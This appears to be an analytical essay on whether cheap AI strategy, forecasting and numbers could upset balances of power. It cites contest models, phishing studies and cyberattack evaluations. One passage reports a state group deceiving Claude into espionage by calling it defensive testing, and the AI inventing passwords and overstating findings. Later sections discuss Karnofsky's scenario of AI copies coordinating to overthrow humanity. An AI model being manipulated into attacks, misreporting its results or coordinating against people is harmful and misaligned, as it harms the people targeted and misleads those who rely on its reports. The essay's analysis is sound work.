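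The board needs a causal forecast, which compares the two actions while everything else stays the same. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests building one from many conditional forecasts, each of which assumes a different combination of the other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations. No human team would work through them all, but an AI system could if someone paid for the extra computation. This could become an important advantage, though the method works only if someone has thought of the right facts, and according to the essay there is no known study of how well it performs.

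Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. The Institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to get around this. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and play it forward many times to measure the decision's effect. They can then score AI systems' forecasts of that effect. Real governments are more complicated than Freeciv ones, so a good score would not mean much by itself. It is more useful to measure how much an AI system's accuracy falls from ordinary to conditional to causal questions, since that drop may be similar outside the game.

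AI systems also have almost no record over long horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, though competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Unlike with human forecasters, developers can give an AI system only the information available at some past date, let it forecast, show it the result, then wipe its memory and start again. In principle, this could give quick feedback on long-range forecasts, provided that the underlying model has not already learned the outcomes in training.

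According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics within the year. The usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly seems to fail when the past is a poor guide. A government planning for competition in AI would be relying on forecasts like these, and so would its rivals.

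In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Felipe Csaszar and colleagues came closer to testing business strategy. They asked language models, managers and investors to predict which of thirty technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The ventures were still raising money, so nobody could know the results. The best models ranked them more accurately than the people did. Such predictions are part of an investor's work, but this was not a full test of strategy, because the results arrived within weeks and no venture changed its behaviour in response to a low ranking from a model.

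Rivals change their behaviour in response to each other's actions. If one shipping line forecasts that another will order ten ships, and orders fifteen first to discourage it, that order may make the forecast false. The other line can also leak a false plan. Accuracy on Metaculus questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting rivals, because something like the price of oil cannot deliberately mislead forecasters.

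AI systems have nevertheless beaten skilled human players at games that involve bluffing. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that their program Pluribus had beaten elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Three years later Meta's Cicero, which negotiates with other players in ordinary language, finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game in an online league for *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal. So hidden information and hostile opponents do not by themselves prevent AI from strategizing well. But poker and *Diplomacy* have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise either against itself as often as its developers like. Shipping has no fixed rules, and the most important moves are often ones nobody had listed as possible. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, says in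 The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions about the future as well as answer them. That would be a step towards noticing unlisted moves, but Shevlane's company sells such a system.

Within strategy, AI's strongest recent result against real people is in persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because a charitable donation is a poor test of whether people will act against their own interests. A rival's negotiator is harder to persuade, because he expects manipulation and can consult colleagues before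 signing anything.

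## When equal skill means equal power

Step 3 of the sceptic's argument is that equal skill gives no decisive advantage, and step 4 adds that the balance of power therefore stays as it is. Both depend on how skill combines with effort and luck. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effective effort into its probability of winning. Gordon Tullock used the best-known one in 1980 to analyse rent-seeking, in which firms spend money to win a monopoly or some other favour from a government. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers battles, strikes, lawsuits, election campaigns and even rivalry between siblings. With a term for skill, the formula is:

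P(A wins) = (sx)^m / [(sx)^m + (ty)^m]

Here x and y are the efforts of sides A and B, measured in units such as soldiers or hours of analysis. Their skills, s and t, are how much each unit of effort achieves, so one hour of analysis at a skill of 2 is worth two hours at a skill of 1. The exponent m, called decisiveness, is how strongly greater effort raises the chance of winning. If A's effective effort (skill times effort) is twice B's, the odds are 2^m to 1 in A's favour. As m grows without limit, the side with more effective effort becomes certain to win. As m approaches zero, the odds approach 1 to 1. Hirshleifer notes that m cannot meaningfully equal zero, so m = 0 below means the limit as m approaches zero.

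When the two sides are equally skilled, s and t cancel out, which leaves odds of (x/y)^m. Their chances are then equal only if they also make equal effort, or if the outcome is pure luck.

Suppose the two shipping lines compete for a contract to carry a carmaker's exports. They have equal skill and each spends $1 million on its bid, but line A uses an AI system whose analysis costs a tenth as much per hour as line B's. Line A can then put ten times as many hours of analysis into its bid.

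| Decisiveness (m) | A's chance of winning with ten times B's effort | Effort A needs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9 times B's |
| 0.5 | 76% | 81 times B's |
| 0.2 | 61% | about 59,000 times B's |
| 0 | 50% | no amount is enough |

*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes an interpretation by Fu and Lu that explains how A can win 91% of the time without being any better at the work. More effort produces more independent attempts of random quality, and each side enters its best one. If A drafts ten bids, B drafts one, and the drafts are equally good on average, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so A has the best draft ten times out of eleven. Some research contests work like this. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) cites a proof that Tullock's formula with m = 1 also describes firms that run parallel trials and submit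 their best design for a patent.

The sceptic is right that unpredictability shrinks the effect of extra effort. At m = 0.2, ten times the effort raises A's chance of winning only from 50% to 61%, and no realistic budget would raise it to 90%. But the effect disappears only when m is zero. A line that won 61% of its contracts against an otherwise equal rival would probably grow as the rival lost business, even though no single contract made much difference.

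That is more of a problem for step 4 than for step 3, because a decisive advantage is a lead over all the other parties combined. If nine lines like B joined forces, they would put in nine units of effort against A's ten, and at m = 1 A's chance of winning would fall from 91% to 53%. So cheap effort can upset the balance between two firms without making either unstoppable, provided the others can cooperate.

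### Luck and bad play

"Nobody strategizes reliably" can mean two things. Outcomes may be mostly noise, as in roulette, so that m is low and even excellent strategy would seldom help. Or everyone may play badly in a game where better play would improve results, as beginners do at chess, so that skill is low on every side and m is high.

Two equally bad rivals each win half the time whether the cause is noise or bad play, so we can't tell which it is by watching them. If A then doubles its skill while effort stays equal, its chance of winning rises to only 53% when noise dominates (m = 0.2), but to 89% when skill matters more (m = 3). The sceptic's argument would therefore hold under noise however clever AI became, as Barak and Edelman's view of long-range strategy implies, but under bad play it holds only until somebody improves. A long record of human failure is compatible with either explanation,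 and so is Betts's view that strategy has weak prospects but sometimes works.

Noise can also upset the existing balance of power. If war were pure luck, a great power would be no more likely to win than a small one. Contests decided by luck preserve the current distribution of power only if they are rare or their stakes are small.

### Evidence from battles

Most of the useful data on decisiveness come from battles. *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (Dupuy Institute, 2016) summarises how Biddle sorted theories of victory into those based on numbers (of troops, people or money), better technology, and force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has. In the formula, numbers count as effort and force employment counts as skill, while technology could raise either.

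Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated m from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using troop numbers to measure effort and allowing for differences between armies. The estimate was about 0.70, which means that an army with twice as many soldiers as an equally effective opponent would win about 62% of the time. For 188 observations from the Second World War, the estimate was about 3.42, which means that an army with a two-to-one advantage would win about 91% of the time. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the later data are ratios of estimated combat power, not troop numbers. The fitted formula identified the winner in 68% of the seventeenth-century battles and 84% of the later cases, while guessing would get about half right.

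Other studies give numbers a smaller role. The Dupuy Institute reports that force ratios were not good predictors of success in either of two sets of battle data. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, found that numerical superiority had kept its crucial role throughout history, but that leadership, morale and surprise also remained important despite advances in weapons. Jia and Skaperdas list the sizes of these effects on the attacker's chance of winning:

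| Change in the attacker's favour | Increase in the chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Better leadership | 45 |
| Better morale | 27 |
| Better intelligence | 26 |
| Better logistics | 20 |
| Surprise | 14 |
| One more unit of force ratio, such as 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1 | 5 |

Technology and training had no statistically significant effect. Taken at face value, these results suggest that better play greatly improves outcomes in battle. This is more consistent with bad play than with noise.

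But the military historians who scored the armies for leadership and morale knew who had won, and may have credited the winners with qualities that nobody noticed beforehand. Jia and Skaperdas cite a reply by Reiter and Stam, who used the same data and argued that if hindsight had badly distorted the scores, nearly every quality would be strongly correlated with victory, and only a few are. That is reassuring about the data as a whole, but less so about leadership, which has the largest effect and is probably hard to judge without knowing the result. The effort that historians record is also partly a result of how the battle went, because a commander who is clearly winning may hold troops back and one who is clearly losing may give up.

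Decisiveness can also change over time. Gennaioli and Voth, in *State Capacity*, studied 374 battles in early modern Europe, where the innovations of the Military Revolution made money increasingly important for winning. In their model, the threat of war discourages rulers from building strong states as long as money has little effect on who wins. Once money becomes critical, internally united states invest in their ability to tax, divided states drop out of the competition, and the gap between them widens. If AI similarly made effort more decisive, it could upset a balance of power without being a better strategist than anyone.

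None of this evidence measures m for grand strategy, since most of the battles in the main data set lasted a day or less. There is even less evidence for business. Jia and colleagues found few attempts to estimate contest functions from real data of any kind, partly because researchers can seldom observe effort directly. In shipping, m is probably above zero, since firms would otherwise have no reason to pay for strategists, but nobody knows by how much.

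### The paradox of power

Even when extra effort improves results, the strong do not necessarily get stronger. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. The richer side improves its relative position only when the decisiveness of the conflict is high enough.

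A simple version of such a struggle shows why. Two sides divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and their fighting efforts determine how they share it. The rich side starts with 180 units and the poor side with 20. At m = 1, the poor side does best by putting all 20 into fighting, because most of the pot comes from the other side's production. The rich side does best by putting in only about 43, since more fighting would shrink the pot. The poor side started with 10% of the resources and ends with 32% of the pot. At m = 4, the poor side still puts everything into fighting and the rich side puts in about 38, but the poor side gets only 7% of the pot.

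This helps the sceptic, because it means that an advantage in resources does not automatically grow. It helps less when one side's effort is cheaper. Suppose that both shipping lines value the contract equally and can choose how much to spend on their bids. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, each then does best by spending as much money as the other, whatever an hour of analysis costs it. If A's analysis costs a tenth as much, A still makes ten times the effort and wins 91% of the time. B's best spending on its bid falls from 25% of the contract's value, when costs are equal, to about 8%, because there is little point in spending heavily on a contest it will probably lose.

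B would fight harder if it had more at stake. If the contract were worth ten times as much to B as to A, B would spend ten times as much money as A, which would exactly cancel A's cost advantage. A small country defending its existence against a large one with little at stake may be in this position. Weaker parties therefore have some protection when they care more about the outcome, but rival shipping lines usually value a contract about equally.

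### Where the formula may mislead

In the formula, ten times the effort is worth exactly as much as ten times the skill. This may be wrong, and a sceptic could reasonably reply that ten drafts are better than one only if somebody can tell which is best. In a patent race, tests can show this, but in an unverifiable domain A may have ten strategies and not know which to choose. If it picks one at random, its chance of winning goes back to 50%. Extra effort would then have to help in some other way, for example by letting A try several strategies on a small scale and drop the ones that fail.

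Physical effort suffers less from this problem. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that means, such as land, sea and air power, are the firmest basis for predicting what a strategy will achieve, because they set physical limits on what armed forces can do. A clever method works only if it also defeats the plans of an intelligent enemy. Extra ships are therefore a more dependable advantage than the extra memos that AI offers first.

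Opponents also adapt, but the formula holds each side's skill and effort fixed. B may copy A's methods, look for allies, or stop bidding for the contracts where analysis counts most. When a rivalry has several fronts, B may concentrate on one. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests* (2026) describes multi-front contests between unequal players as understudied, so there is little theory for predicting how much concentration would help.

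Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that adds a constant to the denominator to allow for draws. If A makes ten units of effort, B makes one, m is 1 and the constant is 11, then A wins about 45% of the time, B wins about 5%, and the other half of the contests are draws, which change nothing. Frequent draws slow the shift in power, though A remains ten times as likely as B to win.

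Hirshleifer had a more basic objection to Tullock's formula. A side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any at all, so neither peace nor surrender can be a stable outcome, although both happen in the world. He proposed an alternative that uses the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^[k(y − x)])

Here k has the same role as m, and x and y now include skill. Hirshleifer thought this version suited conflicts in which the losers have places of refuge, information is poor and the victors get tired or distracted, which seems to describe many real rivalries.

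If both sides get the same AI system, whether the balance of power survives depends on which version is right. Suppose A makes 20 units of effort and B makes 10, and AI multiplies both by ten. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, A's chance of winning stays at 67%, because the ratio of their efforts is unchanged. Under Hirshleifer's alternative with k = 0.04, it rises from 60% to 98%, because the gap has grown from 10 units to 100. Hwang found that the ratio version fitted the seventeenth-century battles better but could not compare the two for the Second World War, so this evidence gives the sceptic only a little support.

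### Four conditions for an unchanged balance

Unless outcomes are pure luck, skill parity preserves a balance of power only if effort stays in balance too. The rivalry also has to survive its own results. For two sides that are now equally powerful, this requires four conditions:

1. Attempts and failures cost both sides the same. Otherwise equal budgets buy unequal effort, and the side that pays more for its failures has less left for the next attempt.
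2. Both sides have equal endurance and numbers. Total effort depends on how many strategists a side has and how long they can keep working, as well as on what each hour costs.
3. Both sides have equal access to the tools. An AI system may be exactly as good as a human expert, but a firm that has both can still do more than a firm that has only the expert. If the system improves, the firm that owns it also gains in skill.
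4. Both sides can survive their losses. An even chance of winning keeps two rivals roughly level over many contests only if the loser can compete again.

If m were zero, the sceptic would not need the conditions about cost, endurance and tools. The condition about survival would still be necessary, because a single unlucky loss can end a rivalry decided by luck.

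## What changes when errors cost less

Equal skill keeps two equal rivals level only if attempts and failures set both back equally. AI can upset that condition even if it makes as many mistakes as people do. A rival that fails loses what it spent on the attempt, suffers a penalty for failing, and loses time before it can try again. When a shipping line loses a bid for a carmaker's exports, it has spent a month of salaries preparing the bid, a customer may now think it careless, and it must wait a year or two until the carmaker next invites bids.

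AI lowers the price of an attempt that consists mainly of reading, calculating and writing. It also shortens the delay between attempts when that time is spent preparing the next one, but it can't make the carmaker invite bids any sooner. The penalty usually stays the same, because an absurd offer annoys the customer whether or not AI drafted it. Espionage is one exception, because a government that uses an AI agent over a network instead of sending a spy abroad mostly risks losing an account rather than a trained officer.

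Cheap forecasts make errors cheap only when acting on them is also cheap, as with an email, a small trade or a piece of software. If a shipping line wrongly expects high freight rates and orders twelve ships, it has to pay for the ships however little it paid for the forecast.

### What a forecast costs

The change is easiest to measure in forecasting, because companies sell both human and AI forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The service took five minutes, charged $8, and gave an answer of 7%, with 212 sources. Preseen's system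 gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

Nobody will know until 2040 which of them was right. When forecasting only a few months ahead, though, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best people, so a buyer who chooses the AI loses little accuracy and saves a lot of money. At $8 each, $10,000 buys 1,250 forecasts. A shipping line could ask about every port, customer and rival on its routes, and ask again when the news changed. Most of those questions were never worth $10,000 each, so somebody in the office guessed. The line can therefore make far more of its decisions with expert-level forecasts, even if no single forecast is better than the one it could have bought before.

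Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give some idea of what this is worth. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the Hindustan Times reports. Astral Codex Ten attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence. Plenty of people can beat these markets, but they may spend hours finding a mispriced question and hours more deciding how to bet, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The developer did not expect to repeat his success, because his system and others like it had already taken the easiest profits. People also tend to write about winners like him. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, which began at $100,000, had grown by a more ordinary 6% since June.

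Developers can wipe a bot's memory between runs, so it can practise on past questions with no penalty for errors and almost no wait for results. It can mispredict the same war fifty times, with different instructions or data each time, using only computing time. But instructions that work on old questions may fit accidents of the past, and in an adversarial domain, a rival's behaviour in 2019 does not show how the rival would have behaved against a better-informed opponent.

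### When an attempt pays

An attempt is worth making, on average, when

pV > c + (1 − p)L

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize, c is the price of the attempt and L is the penalty for failure. Someone who cares only about the average result should go ahead whenever the left side is larger. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the prize is $10,000, so that each attempt brings in $100 on average:

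| Price of an attempt | Penalty for failure | Average result | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | None | Loss of $400 | 5% |
| $5 | None | Gain of $95 | 0.05% |
| $5 | $200 | Loss of $103 | 2% |

If a success is worth $10,000 and each attempt costs $5, someone who fails 99 times out of 100 makes an average profit of $95 per attempt. At the old price of $500, he would have to succeed about 6% of the time to make the same profit. The price cut therefore helps him as much as becoming six times as accurate, but a comparison of skill would not show this gain.

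The last row shows how easily a penalty can reverse this. At these odds, a penalty of more than $101 would make attempts unprofitable even if they were free. A large enough penalty can outweigh any fall in price, because the fall can save at most the full price and the penalty has no upper limit.

Lost time enters through the number of attempts. If each has the same chance p of success and they are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

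1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. A $500 budget that bought one attempt at the old price buys 100 at the new price, which raises the chance of success from 1% to 63%. Someone who needs a week for each attempt can make 52 in a year and has a 41% chance of at least one success. At ten minutes each, 500 attempts take about three and a half days.

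### Why repeated attempts can fail together

The formula for repeated attempts is only as good as its assumption of independence. Suppose that half of all targets have no weakness that the attacker can exploit, and that attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but persistence against any one target is worth much less:

| Attempts on one target | Chance of success if all targets are alike | Chance of success if half are impregnable |
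|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

Each failure is also evidence that the target has no weakness. After a hundred failures, the chance that it has one has fallen from 50% to about 12%. If an attempt costs $5 and failure carries no penalty, the attacker should still keep trying until about 180 attempts have failed.

The attacker can also move to another target. If he tries 500 different targets once each, and their weaknesses are unrelated, his chance of at least one success is back to 99%. Shared failure therefore protects a particular target much better than it protects targets in general. It barely hinders a thief who will take anybody's money, but a shipping line that has to outguess one rival may find that its AI system misreads that rival every time.

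Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the random part of an error from the part that recurs. Fifteen models gave rough numerical estimates many times for each question. Each model's errors varied independently from run to run around its average error for the question, so asking repeatedly would cancel out that variation. But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 when extreme cases counted for less, so switching to another model removes only some of the recurring error.

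*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The paper also simulated twenty firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not purely a measure of error, but it shows that applying to many firms helps much less when the people or programs making the decisions tend to agree.

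For forecasting, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

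independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. At 0.2, a large crowd is worth almost five. Preseen's 8.8% was therefore only weak confirmation of FutureSearch's 7%.

Spiro's figure probably overstates how much bias the models share. It measures error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, which includes error that even perfect forecasters would share. The human range comes from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions, and the models are from the GPT-4o era.

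A low correlation between pairs can also hide cases that everyone gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, although the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore have got more than 94.8% right. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

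How much this matters depends, as it did with the ten strategies, on whether anyone can check the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so someone who could test each answer, as one tests a password, would have got nearly every question right. A majority vote, which requires no checking, was right on 84.3%, worse than the best model alone (90.5%).

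### Phishing and network attacks

Phishing, in which emails trick people into clicking a link, fits the decision rule well because messages cost little to send, most recipients ignore them, and a click shows at once that the attempt worked. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on 101 volunteers who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. Emails from an automated AI system drew clicks as often as those from human experts. Doing the AI system's work by hand took about 34 minutes per recipient, while the system did it for about four cents. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

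This was weak evidence of equal skill. Each group had only about 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a gap of twenty percentage points. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI system tailored a message to each person. In a later trial of 7,741 people at a university, personalised emails written by people got more than twice as many clicks as the AI ones (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

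| Trial | Generic emails | Personalised by AI | Written by people for their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The AI emails in the larger trial cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. If the human writers took as long as in the earlier study and earned the average American wage, each of their clicks would have cost about $80. The AI was clearly worse at the task but hundreds of times cheaper per click. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, adds that the AI models were simple and the recipients had already had security training, so a criminal with better models might do better.

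In tests by Hoxhunt, a security company, AI phishing emails overtook those written by human experts because the experts' emails became less effective. SecurityWeek reports that the AI emails were 31% less effective than the experts' in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) gives the click rates behind these percentages. The AI rate hardly changed, going from 2.9% to 2.78%, while the human rate fell from 4.2% to 2.25%.

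Heiding and colleagues also calculated when phishing is profitable. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate taken from ordinary online marketing, and that each payment is worth $136. An email would then bring in about $1.72, whether an expert or an AI system writes it. The expert's half hour costs about $17 at American wages, so each email loses more than $15. The automated email costs about 63 cents, including a minute of human labor, and earns a profit of about $1.09. Building the system costs about $16,000 more, which takes many thousands of emails to recover.

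The calculation includes no penalty for failure. An average penalty of only $1.11 per failed email would eliminate the profit, so a business that depends on very cheap attempts is very sensitive to small penalties. But even a small penalty is difficult to collect from an anonymous sender in another country.

Espionage against defended organisations is a harder test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation against about thirty companies and government agencies, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group deceived Anthropic's model Claude into doing the work by presenting it as defensive testing. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people mainly approved major steps, sometimes after spending a few minutes reviewing hours of automated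 activity. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The AI often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They could detect a false password as soon as they tried it. Similar errors would do far more damage in a report on a foreign government's intentions, because nobody could quickly find out which parts were invented. Anthropic can see only the use of its own model, so the campaign may have had other parts, and other groups may have done better or worse.

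The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model completed all 32 steps in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few runs, the improvement from three to six could be luck. But even a system that succeeds 30% of the time would have an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five independent runs.

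The institute's other simulated network is an example of a target that repeated attempts alone don't breach. The earlier version of the Anthropic model never completed it, while the newer version did so in three of ten runs. Whether a target can be breached thus depends partly on which system is attacking it, and a defender who has survived five hundred attempts by one model can't assume that the next model will fail too.

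### Where failure stays expensive

The institute's tests left out much of what makes failure costly. The attacker began with access to the network, no defenders were at work, and nothing happened when an action would have set off an alarm. Real failures can alert the opponent. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance a of raising an alarm, after which no attempt can succeed. However many attempts the attacker can afford, his chance of ever succeeding is then

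p / [p + (1 − p)a].

With p at 1% and no alarms, the attacker eventually succeeds. If one failure in a hundred raises the alarm, his chance is about 50%, and if one in ten does, it is 9%. Making more attempts possible cannot raise these figures, because the formula already assumes he can make as many as he likes. Making attempts quickly may even increase the risk of an alarm. The espionage campaign sent thousands of requests at its peak, several a second, and Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually led to its detection. An alarm at one company protects others only if that company or its supplier warns them, as Anthropic did when it notified the affected organisations.

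Defenders can also directly reduce an attack's chance of success. Heiding and colleagues used a language model to look for suspicious emails, and it detected 97% of 363 phishing messages. If a filter did as well in practice, the average income from an automated email would fall from $1.72 to about five cents, well below its cost. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to estimate reliably how much ordinary mail such a filter would block, and senders would adapt to it.

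Retaliation raises the penalty for failure far more than an alarm does. If failure would lose as much as success would gain, the decision rule requires a better than even chance of success, even when planning is free. If failure would lose nine times as much, the required chance is 90%. A government considering an attack on a nuclear power gains very little from cheaper planning, because the expense of planning was not what deterred it. In such decisions, accuracy matters far more than price, and the sceptic is right to compare skill. But much of the rivalry between states consists of spying and probing that seldom leads to war, where the penalty can be small enough for the price of planning to matter.

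Other attempts cannot be repeated. A shipping line decides only once whether to merge with a particular rival, and its chance of success is p. It can sometimes split a large decision into several small ones, for instance by renting two ships for a year before it orders twelve, though some decisions cannot be split. Cheap analysis makes this easier, since somebody has to design the trials, follow them and stop the bad ones. The trials still take time, and they show rivals what the line is planning.

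Legal liability deliberately raises the cost of failure. If courts make the operator of an AI system pay $100,000 for one failed attempt in 500, they add $200 to the average cost of a failure, turning the $95 gain in the earlier example into a loss of $103. This works only if courts can identify who was running the system and can fine someone able to pay. Two shipping lines with head offices and insurers meet both conditions, so liability could do a good deal to stop either of them from flooding customers with careless bids or misleading offers. A state-sponsored espionage group meets neither condition, so it keeps the full advantage of cheap attempts.

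## What persistence and numbers add

Two equally skilled rivals may not stay level if one can outlast or outnumber the other. Suppose a shipping line wants a better berth from a port authority. This may take six years of letters, meetings and objections to other people's plans. The manager who started the campaign changes jobs, her successor prefers his own projects, and the line gives up after the third refusal. Persistence means continuing one campaign without tiring or losing interest, and an AI system could write the sixtieth letter as carefully as the first. Numbers are a separate advantage, which comes from running many copies at once. With two hundred copies, the line could approach two hundred ports in the same week, even if it dropped every campaign after a month.

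METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Extra copies are therefore most useful for work that splits into independent pieces, and persistence is most useful for the rest.

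### Several hundred million copies

The best-known argument from numbers is in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argues that AI systems with only human-like skills could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if enough of them worked together. Other writers had imagined an AI far cleverer than any person doing this.

His estimate rests on the large gap between the cost of training an AI system and the cost of running it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 arithmetic operations to train, and needs 10^14 operations per second to run. The computers that trained it could then run it for

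10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber Google's employees by more than a thousand to one and the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

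Each copy can do whatever a person working remotely could do, and none needs to do it better. Karnofsky can therefore accept that AI systems are only as skilled as people and still reject the sceptic's conclusion. But he also has to assume that these systems coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the question of why they might do so to other essays.

Karnofsky's answer to the "balance of power" objection depends on this premise. The objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, none of them will be able to bring down civilisation. He calls this a reasonable reply to many horror stories about AI, but thinks it fails if the AI systems have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate against us. The outcome then depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans.

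This moves the argument from the balance between rival firms or states to the balance between people and AI. Suppose both shipping lines run ten thousand copies. If each copy works for the line that pays for it, their numbers cancel out, just as equal skill does. If the copies cooperate across the two companies, the lines may stay evenly matched even though neither board controls anything. Karnofsky's answer works only in the second case, and we can't tell from the number of copies which case to expect.

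The figure of 300 million also depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If each needed a hundred times as much, the same computers would support only three million. Critics began to take this possibility seriously when developers released reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its most expensive setting, and a human-level system at that price could not run in anything like the numbers Karnofsky imagined. Running many copies is itself a way of using more computing on a problem, so a developer could choose between a few slow, thorough copies and a larger number of quick ones, though the quick ones might no longer be at human level.

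Prices from late 2026 support the critics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000. Those two figures put average spending above $3,200 a day. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of work by one agent. If 5.7 is an average, an agent-workday cost at least $570. At that price, running one agent day and night for a year would cost about $625,000. A billion dollars would pay for 1,600 such agents, and 300 million agents would cost far more than the yearly output of the world economy.

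This is a rough calculation. Customers probably pay more than OpenAI's own costs, researchers presumably choose expensive models, and prices may fall a lot by 2036. An agent can also finish some tasks several times faster than a person. But even if all this made agents a thousand times cheaper, a billion dollars would pay for only 1.6 million of them for a year.

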